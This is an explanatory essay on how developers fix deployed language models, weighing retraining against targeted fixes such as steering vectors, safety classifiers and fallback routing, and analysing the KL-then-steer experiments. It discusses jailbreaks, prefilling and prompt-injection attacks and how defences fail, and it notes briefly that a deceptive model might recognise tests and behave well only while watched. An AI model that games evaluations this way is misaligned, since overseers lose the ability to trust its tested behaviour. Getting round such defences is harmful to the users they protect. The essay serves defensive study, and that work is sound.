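# Fixing a released AI model without retraining it: the costs of frequent updates for users and for safety

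## How a language model is changed after release

A large language model is a program that continues text. What it has learned is stored in its weights, billions of numbers that determine which word is likely to come next. A developer sets these numbers in two stages. Pre-training adjusts them on a vast amount of text until the model predicts that text well, and post-training turns the model into an assistant that answers questions, follows instructions and declines some requests. The developer then tests the model and releases it, and the public soon finds faults that were not found in testing. For example, the model may flatter people, or explain how to make a poison when the question is presented as part of a story.

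At that point the developer can retrain the model or try a targeted intervention. Retraining here means any further training that changes the weights for all users, from a short run to a new round of post-training. A targeted intervention is a change meant to affect only certain requests or one kind of behaviour and leave the rest as it was. The better choice depends largely on what needs repair, and a commercial chatbot has other parts besides its weights.

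### The layers of a deployed system

Users of OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT do not interact with the model's weights directly, and neither do companies whose software calls a model through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. In many services, a router first chooses which of several models will handle the message. The provider puts a system prompt before the message, a text usually hidden from the user that sets tone, rules and tools. Safety classifiers (separate models, or small probes on the main model's internal signals) check the request, the answer or both, and can stop the exchange. Serving software runs all this on many machines at once and picks each word from the probabilities the weights produce.

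A change to any of these layers can alter a model's answers even if its weights stay the same. In *Model IDs and versioning*, Anthropic warns developers who build on its Claude models that the router, the classifiers and the logic that picks each word may change while the model stays fixed, and that such a change is the most likely cause when a stable model starts to behave differently. In *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), it traced a period of worse answers in August and early September 2025 to three bugs in its infrastructure. OpenAI made a similar but smaller mistake. On 10 January 2026 it shortened the time that GPT-5.2 Thinking spent on a problem, and unintentionally also lowered the "Extended" setting, which users select when they want the model to think for longer. It corrected the mistake on 4 February, according to its *Model Release Notes*.

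### The steps of a retraining update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the year after the model's launch in May 2024. Each update involved new post-training. OpenAI's engineers often tested many small adjustments separately, then combined them in a single candidate model.

Training starts from the pre-trained model and has two parts. In supervised fine-tuning the model learns to imitate ideal answers that people or existing models have written. In reinforcement learning it writes answers of its own, a set of reward signals scores them, and the training algorithm shifts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The signals measure different things, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. In the simplest form the total score is a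 weighted sum:

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

Each r is the score that one signal gives an answer, and each w is the weight the developer gives that signal. Adding another signal makes all the others count for relatively less, even if their weights stay the same. OpenAI suspects that an effect of this kind is why its April 2025 update to GPT-4o made the model flatter its users.

OpenAI then reviews the candidate, starting with offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions on mathematics, coding, conversation and personality. Experts inside the company also talk to the model to find problems that don't show up in the test scores. Safety evaluations can block a launch. As of May 2025, they mostly covered direct harm by a malicious user, along with high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. If the candidate passes, OpenAI runs an A/B test, giving the new version to a small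 number of users and comparing their ratings and patterns of use with those of users who still have the old one. The rollout to everyone begins only after this test.

For its most advanced models, and for products that bring new risks, OpenAI adds red-teaming, in which people or programs deliberately try to make a model misbehave so that the developer can find faults before attackers exploit them. Red-teamers look mainly for jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to do what it was trained to refuse. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the forbidden behaviour. Twenty successes in 1,000 attempts is a rate of 2 percent, but an attacker can try repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 2 percent chance, fifty attempts would give a 64 percent chance of at least one success. A rate therefore means little without the number of tries and the kind of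 attack.

Developers can also use adversarial training, in which they train the model on attacks that worked, each paired with the response it should have given, until those attacks stop working. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi, 2026) classifies 48 ways of altering an existing model. It lists adversarial training among those that change the whole model and those that need thousands of labelled examples or more. Adversarial training is therefore a form of retraining, even when developers use it in response to a single fault.

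### Smaller changes to the weights

Training can be much lighter than this. The best-known light method is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes a block of weights W and learns a small correction to it:

W′ = W + BA

Suppose W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns, the correction takes 65,536 numbers, 1/256 as many as W. Engineers can store the two thin matrices in a separate file, called an adapter, and load or remove it at will. Afdideh and colleagues therefore class swappable adapters with the changes that leave the base model intact and are easy to reverse. Loading an adapter for every user amounts to retraining the model, while loading it only for certain requests is a targeted intervention.

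Two other methods are narrower still. Knowledge editing alters a few weights to correct a particular fact. Unlearning tries to erase a specified list of material, the "forget set", and nothing else. Both fall between the two sides of the dispute, since they change the weights for everyone but target one piece of knowledge or behaviour. They can also be awkward to reverse, because when a change sits inside the model's layers, engineers have to restore a saved copy of the whole model.

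The European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose AI set a threshold for modifications at one third of the computation used in training. European regulators thus come close to assuming that a change requiring little computation is a small one. Hacker and Holweg, cited by Afdideh and colleagues, argue that such a measure may miss methods like knowledge editing, which can alter a model's behaviour substantially with almost no computation.

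### Changes around the weights

The quickest fix is to change the system prompt, because it is only text. But that text comes before every conversation in the product, so a change is less targeted than it looks. On 16 April 2026, Anthropic added an instruction to make its models less wordy in Claude Code, its programming tool. Combined with other prompt changes, the instruction made the models worse at coding, and Anthropic removed it four days later.

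A steering vector changes a model's activations, the long lists of intermediate numbers the model computes from its input as it runs. Engineers can find a direction in these numbers that corresponds to some behaviour, such as refusing, and add it during the run to push the model toward that behaviour. The stored weights do not change, and the effect stops when the run ends. The provider can apply the vector to all requests or only to those that set off a trigger.

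A classifier can keep a request from the model or an answer from the user. It leaves the model's behaviour unchanged, so the model could still write the forbidden answer. The classifiers that Anthropic runs on Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 check every request, including everything the model reads as well as what the user typed. Anthropic explains in *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* that a web page or an attached file can trigger a classifier.

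When a classifier blocks a request, another and usually less capable model often answers instead, which is called a fallback. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes this mechanism for software developers. The classifier stops the request and reports a category, such as cybersecurity or biology. If the developer has switched fallback on, the system runs the request again on the model that Anthropic recommends for that category. Some categories have no substitute, so the refusal stands. If the classifier intervenes while an answer is appearing on the screen, the second model continues from the text so far. Blocking one message can also change the model for the rest of the conversation. For about an hour afterwards, the system tries to send later requests in that conversation straight to the substitute, and in the chat application the less capable model stays selected until the user switches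 back.

Classifiers also produce false positives, meaning they flag harmless requests. Anthropic acknowledges that legitimate security work, life-science research and machine learning can all trigger its checks. As of September 2026, it charged for refusals that came before any output only in categories where it measured few false positives, which included biology but not cybersecurity. Even a low false positive rate affects many requests on a popular service. A classifier that wrongly flags one in 200 harmless requests will interrupt 50,000 of every ten million harmless requests.

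A developer may address one fault at several of these layers in turn. By late September 2025 OpenAI was testing a router that moved sensitive and emotional messages to models better suited to them. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, stressed in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that the switch applied message by message and was temporary. OpenAI then added retraining while keeping the router. On 3 October it released a version of GPT-5 Instant, its faster model, trained to recognise distress, and began routing conversations that showed distress to that model, according to its notes.

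### Going back and switching off

A rollback returns all users to an earlier version. It is possible only if the old version still exists, and someone has to notice the fault in time. In June 2025 OpenAI rolled back an update to its small reasoning model o4-mini less than a week after deploying it, because automated monitoring had detected a rise in content flags. The update was meant to improve the length of the model's answers.

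Withdrawing access to a model is the bluntest measure. OpenAI's *Deprecations* promises API customers at least six months' notice for a generally available model and three months' for a specialised variant, but a preview may be withdrawn with as little as two weeks' notice. OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw models sooner for safety or legal compliance.

| Change | What it alters | Whose requests it affects | How fast | How to undo it |
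|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full post-training | Potentially all the weights | Everyone's | Slowest: training and review, then a rollout (two days for OpenAI in April 2025) | Roll back to the previous version |
| Adapter (LoRA) | A small addition to the weights | Everyone's, or only those for which the provider loads it | A short training run, plus tests | Remove the adapter |
| Knowledge editing or unlearning | Some of the weights | Everyone's, though the aim is one fact or skill | Often little computation, plus tests | Restore a saved copy |
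| System prompt | The text before each conversation | Everyone's in that product | Hours | Put the old text back |
| Steering vector | Activations during a run | Everyone's, or only selected requests | Fast once the vector exists | Stop adding it |
| Safety classifier | A check on requests or answers | It checks all and interrupts those it flags | Slow to build, quick to adjust | Loosen it or switch it off |
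| Fallback | Which model answers | Flagged requests, often the rest of the conversation too | Fast if the classifier and second model exist | Change the routing rule |
| Rollback | The version in service | Everyone's | About 24 hours for OpenAI in April 2025 | Release the newer version again |
| Withdrawal | Access to a model | All its users' | Immediate in principle; notice usually runs to weeks or months | Reopen access, if the provider kept the weights |

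### What users mean by "the model changed"

Users see none of these layers. They notice that the answers are different, and three quite separate events can produce that impression.

A developer can change a released model's behaviour without changing its name. On 22 January 2026, OpenAI announced a new default personality for GPT-5.2 Instant, made through the system prompt. On 10 February it announced another change to the model's style, which it said gave answers a more measured tone and put important information nearer the top, but it did not say how it had made the change. An outsider who compared answers from early January with answers from March would find a difference but could not tell which part of the system had caused it.

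Replacing a model with a new one is a bigger change. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it retired several older models from ChatGPT, including GPT-4o. *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025) reports that many users were very unhappy about the loss. Later replacements were sometimes more gradual. Paying users could keep GPT-5.3 Instant for three months after GPT-5.5 Instant became the default, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026). A replacement can still happen in the middle of a conversation. When OpenAI removed the GPT-5.1 models in March 2026, existing chats continued on the successor models.

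A company can change the answers users get without changing any model, by changing which model receives their questions. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* reports that on 11 December 2025 OpenAI stopped sending harder questions to more powerful models for free users and subscribers to its cheap Go plan. Those users then got GPT-5.2 Instant by default.

Users' anger when a developer removes a model is evidence about replacing models. It is only indirect evidence about whether a developer should make small repairs to the weights of a model that stays available.

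### Snapshots and published weights

Businesses that build on a model want protection from these changes, so providers offer snapshots. A snapshot is a version of a model, traditionally with a date in its name, whose weights the provider promises not to change. An alias is a name that points to a snapshot and may later point to a different one. Before its 4.6 generation of models, Anthropic used both. For example, the alias claude-sonnet-4-5 points to the latest dated version of that model. From the 4.6 generation on, a name without a date is a fixed snapshot, which Anthropic acknowledges is commonly misunderstood. At OpenAI, the undated name gpt-5.6 is an alias that points to GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the company's *Changelog*.

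If a provider promises never to change a snapshot's weights, any fault in them remains, and the provider can only compensate for it from outside the model, for instance with a classifier. A retrained version has to be released under a new name, and customers decide when to switch to it, until the provider retires the old one. OpenAI set 23 October 2026 as the end of API access to its first GPT-4o snapshot, dated 13 May 2024.

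All of this assumes that the provider runs the model. Some developers publish the weights for anyone to download, as OpenAI did in August 2025 with gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, which it designed for teams that want to run and customise a model on their own machines or with a hosting company. The developer can publish a corrected version, but it cannot delete the copies people have downloaded or make them install the new one. It also cannot impose a classifier or a system prompt, because whoever runs a copy can remove them. Only the person or company running a copy can patch or retrain it.

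## The argument for targeted fixes, and the arguments against it

A provider that runs its own model can use any of these layers, but in *Steering Without Side Effects*, Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues (2024) argue for leaving the weights alone. Most requests to a model are harmless, and frequent retraining makes the model unstable for the people who send those requests. They conclude that a fix should act only on the requests that cause trouble.

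### The premises

The case for targeted fixes starts from the faults that appear after release. Developers red-team their models and train them on known attacks, yet new jailbreaks keep arising. A model that behaved well in plain chat may also need more caution once it can search the web or read sensitive documents. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) gives further reasons why testing misses faults. Some dangers arise only when a model meets other systems or organisations, and some harms take a long time to develop. A deceptive model might also recognise a test and behave well until it is over.

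Stickland and colleagues assume that most requests are unproblematic, which is hard to doubt for a general chatbot, but retraining affects everyone who uses the model. People use language models in very different ways, and many build agents, programs in which a model uses tools to carry out a task in several steps. Fine-tuning the whole model in response to one jailbreak may change its behaviour in all of these workflows. The developer also has to train and redeploy the model, which takes logistical work and risks a regression, where something that worked with the old version fails with the new one.

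They conclude that the provider should use a probe to check each request and add a steering vector only if the request looks suspicious. Although the machines process many requests together, each request can receive its own vector or none, so ordinary requests pass through unaltered.

The paper gives no evidence for its premise about users. The abstract says that frequent retraining "results in unstable user experience", while the body says only that whole-model fine-tuning "could create unacceptable instability". The paper supports neither claim with a measurement or a citation. The experiments, on a small model called Llama-2-chat-7B, measured how often attacks succeeded and how good the answers were. They involved no users and did not compare successive versions of a product. The premise may well be true, but showing that would take other evidence.

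The argument also depends on a classifier that can tell the problem requests from the rest. The rarity of bad requests helps the argument in one way, but it also makes false alarms a larger share of what the classifier flags. Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous, and a classifier catches 90 percent of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others. Out of a million requests, it flags 900 dangerous ones and 9,990 harmless ones, so about eleven in twelve of the requests it interrupts are harmless.

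What matters to ordinary users is therefore a comparison. Let d be the share of harmless requests that get a worse answer after retraining, f the share that the classifier wrongly flags, and h the share of those flagged requests that get a worse answer because of the intervention. The targeted fix does less damage only if

f × h < d

If the classifier wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless requests and the intervention spoils half of those answers, it spoils 0.5 percent of all answers to harmless requests. By this measure, the targeted fix is better than retraining only if retraining would have spoiled more than 0.5 percent.

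Most of the technical work in *Steering Without Side Effects* goes into reducing h. The method trains the model once so that steering vectors hardly disturb its ordinary answers, and the developer can then apply different vectors without further training. Stickland and colleagues regard steering as an addition to fine-tuning and do not claim it as a replacement. Because more than one in ten attacks still succeeded against their best combination, they also consider the method unsuitable where failure is unacceptable.

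### Patches and rapid response

*Patching LLMs Like Software* (Arif, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) compares fixing a released model to fixing ordinary software, whose makers send out small patches between major versions. The paper's patch is a set of 50 learned vectors that the system places before every input. This adds 0.003 percent to Llama-2-7B's parameter count. Training adjusts the vectors until the model's answers resemble those of a safer reference model.

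They justify patching by claiming that major updates are costly and come only once or twice a year. But OpenAI says it made five major updates to GPT-4o in a year. The patch also requires a safer model to imitate, so someone must already have done the retraining. Although the patch has a narrow aim, its vectors are placed before every input, so it affects every user.

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar recommendation without relying on any claim about unstable service. It argues that permanent defences have failed, since attackers have publicly broken some of the best within hours of release, and a decade of research on similar attacks against image-recognition systems has brought little progress. It therefore proposes that developers watch for new jailbreaks and block each whole class after seeing a few examples, rather than look for a model that resists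 everything. A language model writes many variants of each example, and the developer uses them to train or adjust a defence. In the paper's experiments, fine-tuning the classifier that screens requests worked best. This still required training, though it left the main model's weights unchanged.

Under this strategy, some attacks will succeed before the developer blocks them. Peng and colleagues assume that the developer can recognise a harmful answer afterwards but cannot always do so as the user receives it. The success of rapid response depends on how quickly the developer finds the attack and deploys a defence, and on how much harm happens in between. It suits misuse that takes a long series of exchanges, or attackers who try a new jailbreak on something trivial, such as a swear word, before they attempt anything dangerous. Peng and colleagues warn that it may be inadequate where a single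 answer can cause great harm.

### Deployment corrections

O'Brien and colleagues address catastrophic risks, so their measures are broader. A "deployment correction" restricts access to some or all of a released model's functions, for some or all users. They sort these corrections into five groups.

| What the developer restricts | Measures |
|---|---|
| Users | Block people or groups who misuse the model; keep access only for an approved list |
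| Frequency of access | Cap the number of prompts, calls to outside programs, end users or applications |
| Capabilities and features | Shorten the text the model can take in at once; reset sessions; stop customers fine-tuning the model; filter outputs; remove a dangerous capability; limit how many users one running copy serves; limit the model's freedom to set its own sub-goals |
| Uses | Forbid high-stakes applications; offer narrower versions of the model; cut off browsing and other tools |
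| Availability as a whole | Withdraw the model; power down its machines; delete it; bar its return until an independent review approves |

Only some of these measures are targeted interventions. Blocking an account affects one customer, but a cap on text length affects everyone, and removing a capability by fine-tuning is retraining. The developer can combine measures to suit the threat. In one of the paper's hypothetical cases, a company discovers people using its model to destabilise a small country's government. It lowers the hourly limit on prompts for everyone except approved customers, such as emergency services, and lifts the restriction some months later.

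The framework separates containment from remediation. If a user is designing a dangerous pathogen with the model's help, the developer can contain the incident by disabling the account. If the design has already circulated, containment has failed. Remediation addresses the cause, for instance by training the model not to produce such designs. It takes longer because the developer must test whether the repair works and whether it has created new faults. On this account, patching and retraining are successive stages of one response, and the patch gives the developer time to make the repair.

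A developer may still hesitate to act, because withdrawing a model that thousands of businesses use could break their products and drive those businesses to a competitor. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, but both did so before many customers depended on the models. O'Brien and colleagues hope that a range of milder measures will make it easier to act early. In a later summary, *Deployment corrections*, O'Brien (2024) cautions that the framework is "not a silver bullet".

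### The case for retraining often

A patch outside the weights leaves the fault inside them, and anyone who gets past the patch can still exploit it. Retraining can weaken or remove the fault, and the repair may extend to attacks nobody has tried yet. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company has used automated attackers in training each new production model since GPT-5.3. An early attacker found a type of prompt injection (an attack that plants instructions in the material a model reads) that used fake reasoning. The attack succeeded at least 95 percent of the time against GPT-5.1 and less than 10 percent against GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also reports that normal capabilities did not suffer. But these are the company's own tests, and they compare different models, so they cannot show what a small retraining run would do to a model already in service.

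A repair in the weights also reaches every product built on the model. *Mind the Gaps* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from programming. When a software library changes, a language model keeps writing code for the old version, and the same defect appears in every tool that uses the model. One correction to the model would fix them all. This example supports changing the weights, but it doesn't show whether to edit them directly or retrain the model. Gu and colleagues prefer a small, calculated edit.

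Patches also accumulate, which can make a system harder to improve. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* describes how engineers who train one model to correct another, then add a further correction on top, can reach an "improvement deadlock", in which making any one part more accurate makes the whole system worse. A chatbot with a separate classifier, steering vector and prompt instruction for each past fault could reach the same deadlock. The paper suggests teaching the original model the corrections or accepting the extra work of building a separate model.

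Defenders of patching can argue that a patch can also cover failures no one has seen yet. Rapid response aims for this by generating variants of known attacks. *Harness-R1* (2026) provides evidence from outside safety. Several language models were each shown ten failures of a model whose weights did not change, and each wrote one patch to the software around it. The researchers then tested the patches on tasks the patch-writers had not seen. With Gemma-3-27B as the writer, the average gain over several benchmarks was 9.3 points. With the larger Qwen2.5-72B it was only 1.0, and one benchmark score fell. A patch can therefore generalise, but much depends on which model writes it, and these tasks involved no attacker trying to get round it.

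Repairs to the weights do not always generalise either. *A Semantic-based Optimization Approach for Repairing LLMs* (2025) describes a model that wrote "script" instead of "job" in a command for submitting a computing job. All the repair methods corrected that word, but two also made the model write "job" one step too early. Local weight repair is much narrower than a full round of post-training, so this result is weak evidence against retraining in general.

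The accumulation of targeted fixes also has a remedy, but it somewhat weakens the case for them because it requires retraining. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a commercial safety classifier that its operators retrain in each round from the same starting model, on examples from all past rounds. Before deployment, they check its accuracy on the new kind of case and measure the largest loss of accuracy on any old kind. This replaces a stack of corrections with a single classifier. A mistake in the retraining affects which requests the system flags, but not the main model's answers to the others.

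Advocates of retraining can adopt the same precautions. *Pioneer Agent* (2026) presents a system that retrains small models on failures from live use, starting from the base model each time. It releases the result only if it passes a check for regressions, and the operator can undo a change by returning to the previous training data. The regression check may answer the worry about instability, but only for behaviour the tests cover, and they are unlikely to cover a customer's private workflow. Each update also needs a new safety assessment, since O'Brien and colleagues list incremental updates released without one as a source of new risk.

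### The case for keeping released versions fixed

Businesses write prompts, tests and whole programs around the behaviour of a particular model, including its mistakes, so an improved model can work less well in their software. The developer may not know whom a change would hurt. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* describes "undeclared consumers", systems that use a model's output without the knowledge of the people who maintain it. The developer can't warn these users or test their software in advance, so the safest course is to change nothing. OpenAI and Anthropic apply this reasoning commercially by offering model snapshots, though they promise only to keep the weights fixed.

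Taken strictly, the position also rules out targeted fixes, because a new classifier can break a customer's program by blocking a request that went through the day before. Stickland and colleagues share the concern for existing workflows but accept this smaller disturbance.

A frozen model can become less useful and more dangerous without anyone altering it, because libraries change, customers connect new tools and attackers publish new jailbreaks. It may also harm people who have never used it and never agreed to the stability that the provider promised its customers. O'Brien and colleagues therefore want developers to reserve in their contracts the right to make corrections, and to require customers in critical fields to keep a fallback. Corrections made outside the model leave its weights unchanged, so customers keep most of their stability until the provider retires the model, as OpenAI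 did with GPT-4o in ChatGPT.

### The case for holding the release

Patching and retraining both fix a fault after it has reached the public, which is too late if the harm is irreversible, as it would be if a pathogen design had circulated. O'Brien and colleagues, who study emergency measures, still call prevention "the best cure" and note that modern safety engineering tries to eliminate hazards at the design stage. Writing about prompt injection, Willison argues that 99 percent is a failing grade in application security because a motivated attacker will find the remaining gap. He likes OpenAI's plan to detect and block attack campaigns centrally, but the plan cannot help the first users a new attack reaches.

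Some companies have accepted a limited form of this view. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found commitments in companies' safety policies to stop deployment if dangerous capabilities emerged before suitable protections were ready. These capabilities include help with biological weapons and cyberattacks. Because the commitments concern severe dangers of this kind, a developer could keep them and still release a model that flatters its users.

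Waiting until a model is sound is generally difficult because its last faults take so much testing to find. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) estimates how much for a model in a fixed area of use. A few common kinds of failure account for most errors, and testers find these easily. Each further kind multiplies the number of failures testers must observe by about 1.7, so finding five more kinds takes about 15 times as many, and ten more takes about 220 times as many. These figures come from a theoretical model and count errors regardless of severity. Attackers deliberately look for rare failures, and in the worst case they need only one.

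Developers may never fully fix some faults. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), which describes how the company retrains its browser agent against new attacks, says prompt injection is unlikely ever to be completely solved. A developer that waited for a complete solution would never release such a product. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) points out that later integrations and uses can create new risks, so even a product that is safe at release may not stay safe. A developer can instead start with a small list of approved users and widen access as it learns more.

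A developer can't use that compromise after publishing a model's weights, which is why O'Brien and colleagues exclude such models from their framework. Arif and colleagues propose a patch small enough to send to everyone who runs a copy, but someone who wants the harmful behaviour would not install it. So when the weights are published and the harms are severe, neither patching nor retraining is a good answer to the argument for holding back the release.

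### The factual questions

Much of this dispute concerns quantities that someone could measure. Each claim below depends on the question beside it.

| Claim | Question |
|---|---|
| Testing before release misses faults | How many serious faults do developers find first, and how many do users or attackers find? |
| Most requests are harmless, so a fix can spare them | How many harmless requests does a classifier flag, and how much worse do their answers become? |
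| Retraining changes behaviour for everyone | How often does a new version fail at something the old one did well? |
| Such changes make the service unstable for users | Do users notice them, and do they lose time, money or trust as a result? |
| Redeployment is laborious and risky | What does a retraining run cost, with its tests, compared with building and maintaining a classifier? |
| A fix in the weights generalises better than a patch | Which of them stops more attacks devised after the fix? |
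| People need released versions to stay fixed | How much of their software breaks when a model changes, and how much risk builds up when it does not? |
| Some harms cannot wait for a repair | How much damage can occur between the first successful attack and the fix? |

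## Laboratory experiments on targeted interventions

A laboratory experiment can measure how much a targeted fix reduces the bad behaviour and how much it disturbs the model's other behaviour. In 2024 Stickland and colleagues measured both for KL-then-steer, the method they recommend. Their experiment is the most direct test of their argument, but it supports that argument less strongly than their headline figure suggests.

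### How KL-then-steer works

The experiment used Llama-2-chat-7B, an open model that Meta released in 2023 after extensive safety training. The researchers began with requests for bad behaviour, such as how to hot-wire a car, each paired with an answer that refuses and an answer that complies. They ran both versions through the model and recorded the activations at the last token (a word or part of a word). The model processes text in 32 successive layers, and each layer has its own activations. At each layer the researchers averaged the activations for the good answers and subtracted the average for the bad ones:

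v = (1/N) × [Σ h(goodᵢ) − Σ h(badᵢ)]

N is the number of pairs, and h is the activations at that layer. Both answers in a pair concern the same request, so its subject largely cancels out, and v mostly captures the difference between refusing and complying. While the model runs, the system adds the vector at every position in layers 2 to 22:

h′ = h + kv

The number k sets the strength. An engineer can double the push by doubling k, without any training.

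Strong steering also damages ordinary answers, because the model never met such activations in training. KL-then-steer therefore trains the model in advance to tolerate them. At each step the system takes ordinary questions, adds a random vector, and compares the model's next-word probabilities with those of the original model without a vector. It measures the gap with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

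D(P‖Q) = Σ P(w) × ln[P(w)/Q(w)]

P(w) is the probability the steered model gives the word w, Q(w) is the probability in the original model, and the sum runs over all possible next words. The result is zero if the two models agree completely. Suppose the original model begins its answer with "Sure" 80 percent of the time and "Sorry" 20 percent, while the steered model splits evenly between them. The divergence is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.2), or about 0.22. Training adjusts the weights to minimize the average divergence.

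The random vectors came from contrasting sentences about bad themes, such as crime, with sentences about harmless ones, such as tennis. Their strength and direction varied, and in one batch out of eight the system added no vector, which helped preserve the model's normal performance. The run used 200,000 ordinary conversations and took about 12 hours on one graphics processor. It changed the weights for every user, so it was itself a form of retraining, but the developer needs to do it only once.

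Steering vectors remained effective at making the model refuse jailbreaks, even though it had been trained to ignore such vectors. Stickland and colleagues attribute this to the training data, which taught the model to resist steering on ordinary questions that look very different from jailbreaks. If they are right, steering may have less effect on a harmful request worded like an ordinary question. The paper does not show whether this happens, because it gives one combined success rate for plainly worded requests and jailbreaks.

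### What the steered model gained and lost

The researchers applied ten jailbreak formats to requests about illegal activity and about racial and national bias, and mixed these with plain requests on 14 subjects. Another language model graded the answers from 1 to 4, and the researchers counted a 3 or 4 as a successful attack. They also tried prefilling, a much stronger attack, on 50 requests, so each answer changes its success rate by 2 percentage points. To measure ordinary usefulness, they used MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversational questions on subjects such as mathematics and coding. GPT-4 scores the answers out of 10.

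| Model | Steering strength (size of k) | Jailbreak success | Prefilling success | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 20.3% | 92% | 6.53 |
| Original | 0.5 | 19.3% | 86% | 6.05 |
| Original | 0.75 | 17.6% | 74% | 4.67 |
| Original with light fine-tuning | None | 14.3% | 78% | 6.43 |
| Original with light fine-tuning | 0.125 | 13.4% | 80% | 6.17 |
| Original with a system prompt that calls the request suspicious | None | 11.6% | 90% | 3.54 |
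| KL-then-steer | None | 20.4% | 90% | 6.63 |
| KL-then-steer | 0.5 | 17.7% | 88% | 6.43 |
| KL-then-steer | 0.75 | 17.6% | 74% | 5.17 |
| KL-then-steer with light fine-tuning | None | 16.2% | 82% | 6.57 |
| KL-then-steer with light fine-tuning | 0.125 | 13.5% | 76% | 6.30 |

The training reduces side effects. At a steering strength of 0.75, the prepared model and the original resisted attacks equally well, but the prepared model scored half a point higher on MT-Bench. Both still answered ordinary questions much worse than an unsteered model. The cautious system prompt cut jailbreaks further than any steering in the table, but it made the model refuse so many harmless requests that its MT-Bench score nearly halved.

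Light fine-tuning alone worked better than steering alone. The researchers spent about 50 minutes training a LoRA adapter on 768 examples, half of them drawn from the paired answers that produced the steering vector. Jailbreaks then succeeded 14.3 percent of the time, compared with 17.6 percent under the strongest steering, and ordinary answers hardly got worse. This is why Stickland and colleagues present steering as an addition to fine-tuning. The small retraining run also needed less computation than the preparation for steering, which makes the patch harder to justify on this model.

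They claim in their abstract that their best method prevents 44 percent of jailbreaks while keeping helpfulness almost unchanged. No row in the table gives that figure. Combining KL-then-steer, light fine-tuning and a weak vector reduced jailbreak success by a third, from 20.3 to 13.5 percent, and lowered the MT-Bench score by 3.5 percent. Fine-tuning without steering already reduced jailbreak success by 30 percent. In an appendix, a version with a much smaller adapter reduced it by 48 percent, to 10.6 percent, but with an MT-Bench score of 6.10. The lowest rate with the normal system prompt, 7.7 percent, came from using that small adapter and a weak vector on the original model, without the KL training, and the MT-Bench score was 6.01. The data thus support a reduction of about a third with a small loss of quality, or of a half or more with a larger loss.

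Steering did better against a fault that involves no attacker, the model's tendency to agree with the user. The researchers gave the model multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions, together with a randomly chosen answer that the user supposedly favoured. The original model picked the user's answer 71 percent of the time. The KL-then-steer model, with a vector built from 40 other examples, picked it 35 percent of the time. It also answered 41 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 28 percent for the original, and its MT-Bench score of 6.61 was slightly higher than the original's. A system prompt that told the original model to use its own judgement reduced the share of answers matching the user's only to 56 percent. Both repairs used the same prepared model, so the second needed only a new vector. However, the examples used to build the vector came from the same set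 of questions as the test, and agreeing with a suggested option is a much simpler fault than flattering someone in a long conversation.

### The trigger and the base rate

In all these tests the system steered every request. To steer only the suspicious ones, Stickland and colleagues also trained a probe. It takes the activations h at layer 20, multiplies them by a list of learned weights w, and converts the sum into a probability:

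p(harmful) = σ(w·h)

The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The training set had 7,500 prompts, half of them potentially harmful. Probes at earlier layers would have added less delay but performed poorly. For comparison, the researchers tried Llama Guard 2, a separate classifier about as large as the model it was guarding.

The probe flagged 67 percent of the attack set and Llama Guard 2 flagged 70 percent. The probe also flagged 20 percent of the MT-Bench questions, while Llama Guard 2 flagged none. Some requests in the attack set, such as one for a story about a crime, were not clearly harmful, so the attack-set figures understate how well both methods detected harmful requests.

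Most of the benefit disappeared when the probe selected which requests to steer. Against the KL-then-steer model, 20.4 percent of the attacks succeeded without steering, 17.7 percent with steering on every request, and 19.6 percent with steering only on flagged requests. The complete system, which the paper argues for, thus stopped about one in 25 of the attacks that succeeded without steering. Llama Guard 2 did a little better, with 19.2 percent and no loss on MT-Bench. If the probe had missed attacks at random, about two thirds of the benefit should have remained, but less than a third did. The probe may have missed mainly the attacks that steering could stop, although differences this small could also be chance.

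The probe's false positives matter even more once harmful requests are rare. Of a million requests, suppose one in 1,000 is harmful:

| | Requests | Share flagged | Number steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 1,000 | 67% | 670 |
| Harmless | 999,000 | 20% | 199,800 |

The system steers about 298 harmless requests for every harmful one. If the vector spoiled one in 100 of those harmless answers, almost 2,000 people would get a worse answer, three times the number of harmful requests steered. The vector's effect on harmless requests is therefore the system's most important property. With a false positive rate of 20 percent, steering does less damage than retraining only if the share of steered answers it spoils is less than five times the share of all answers that retraining would spoil.

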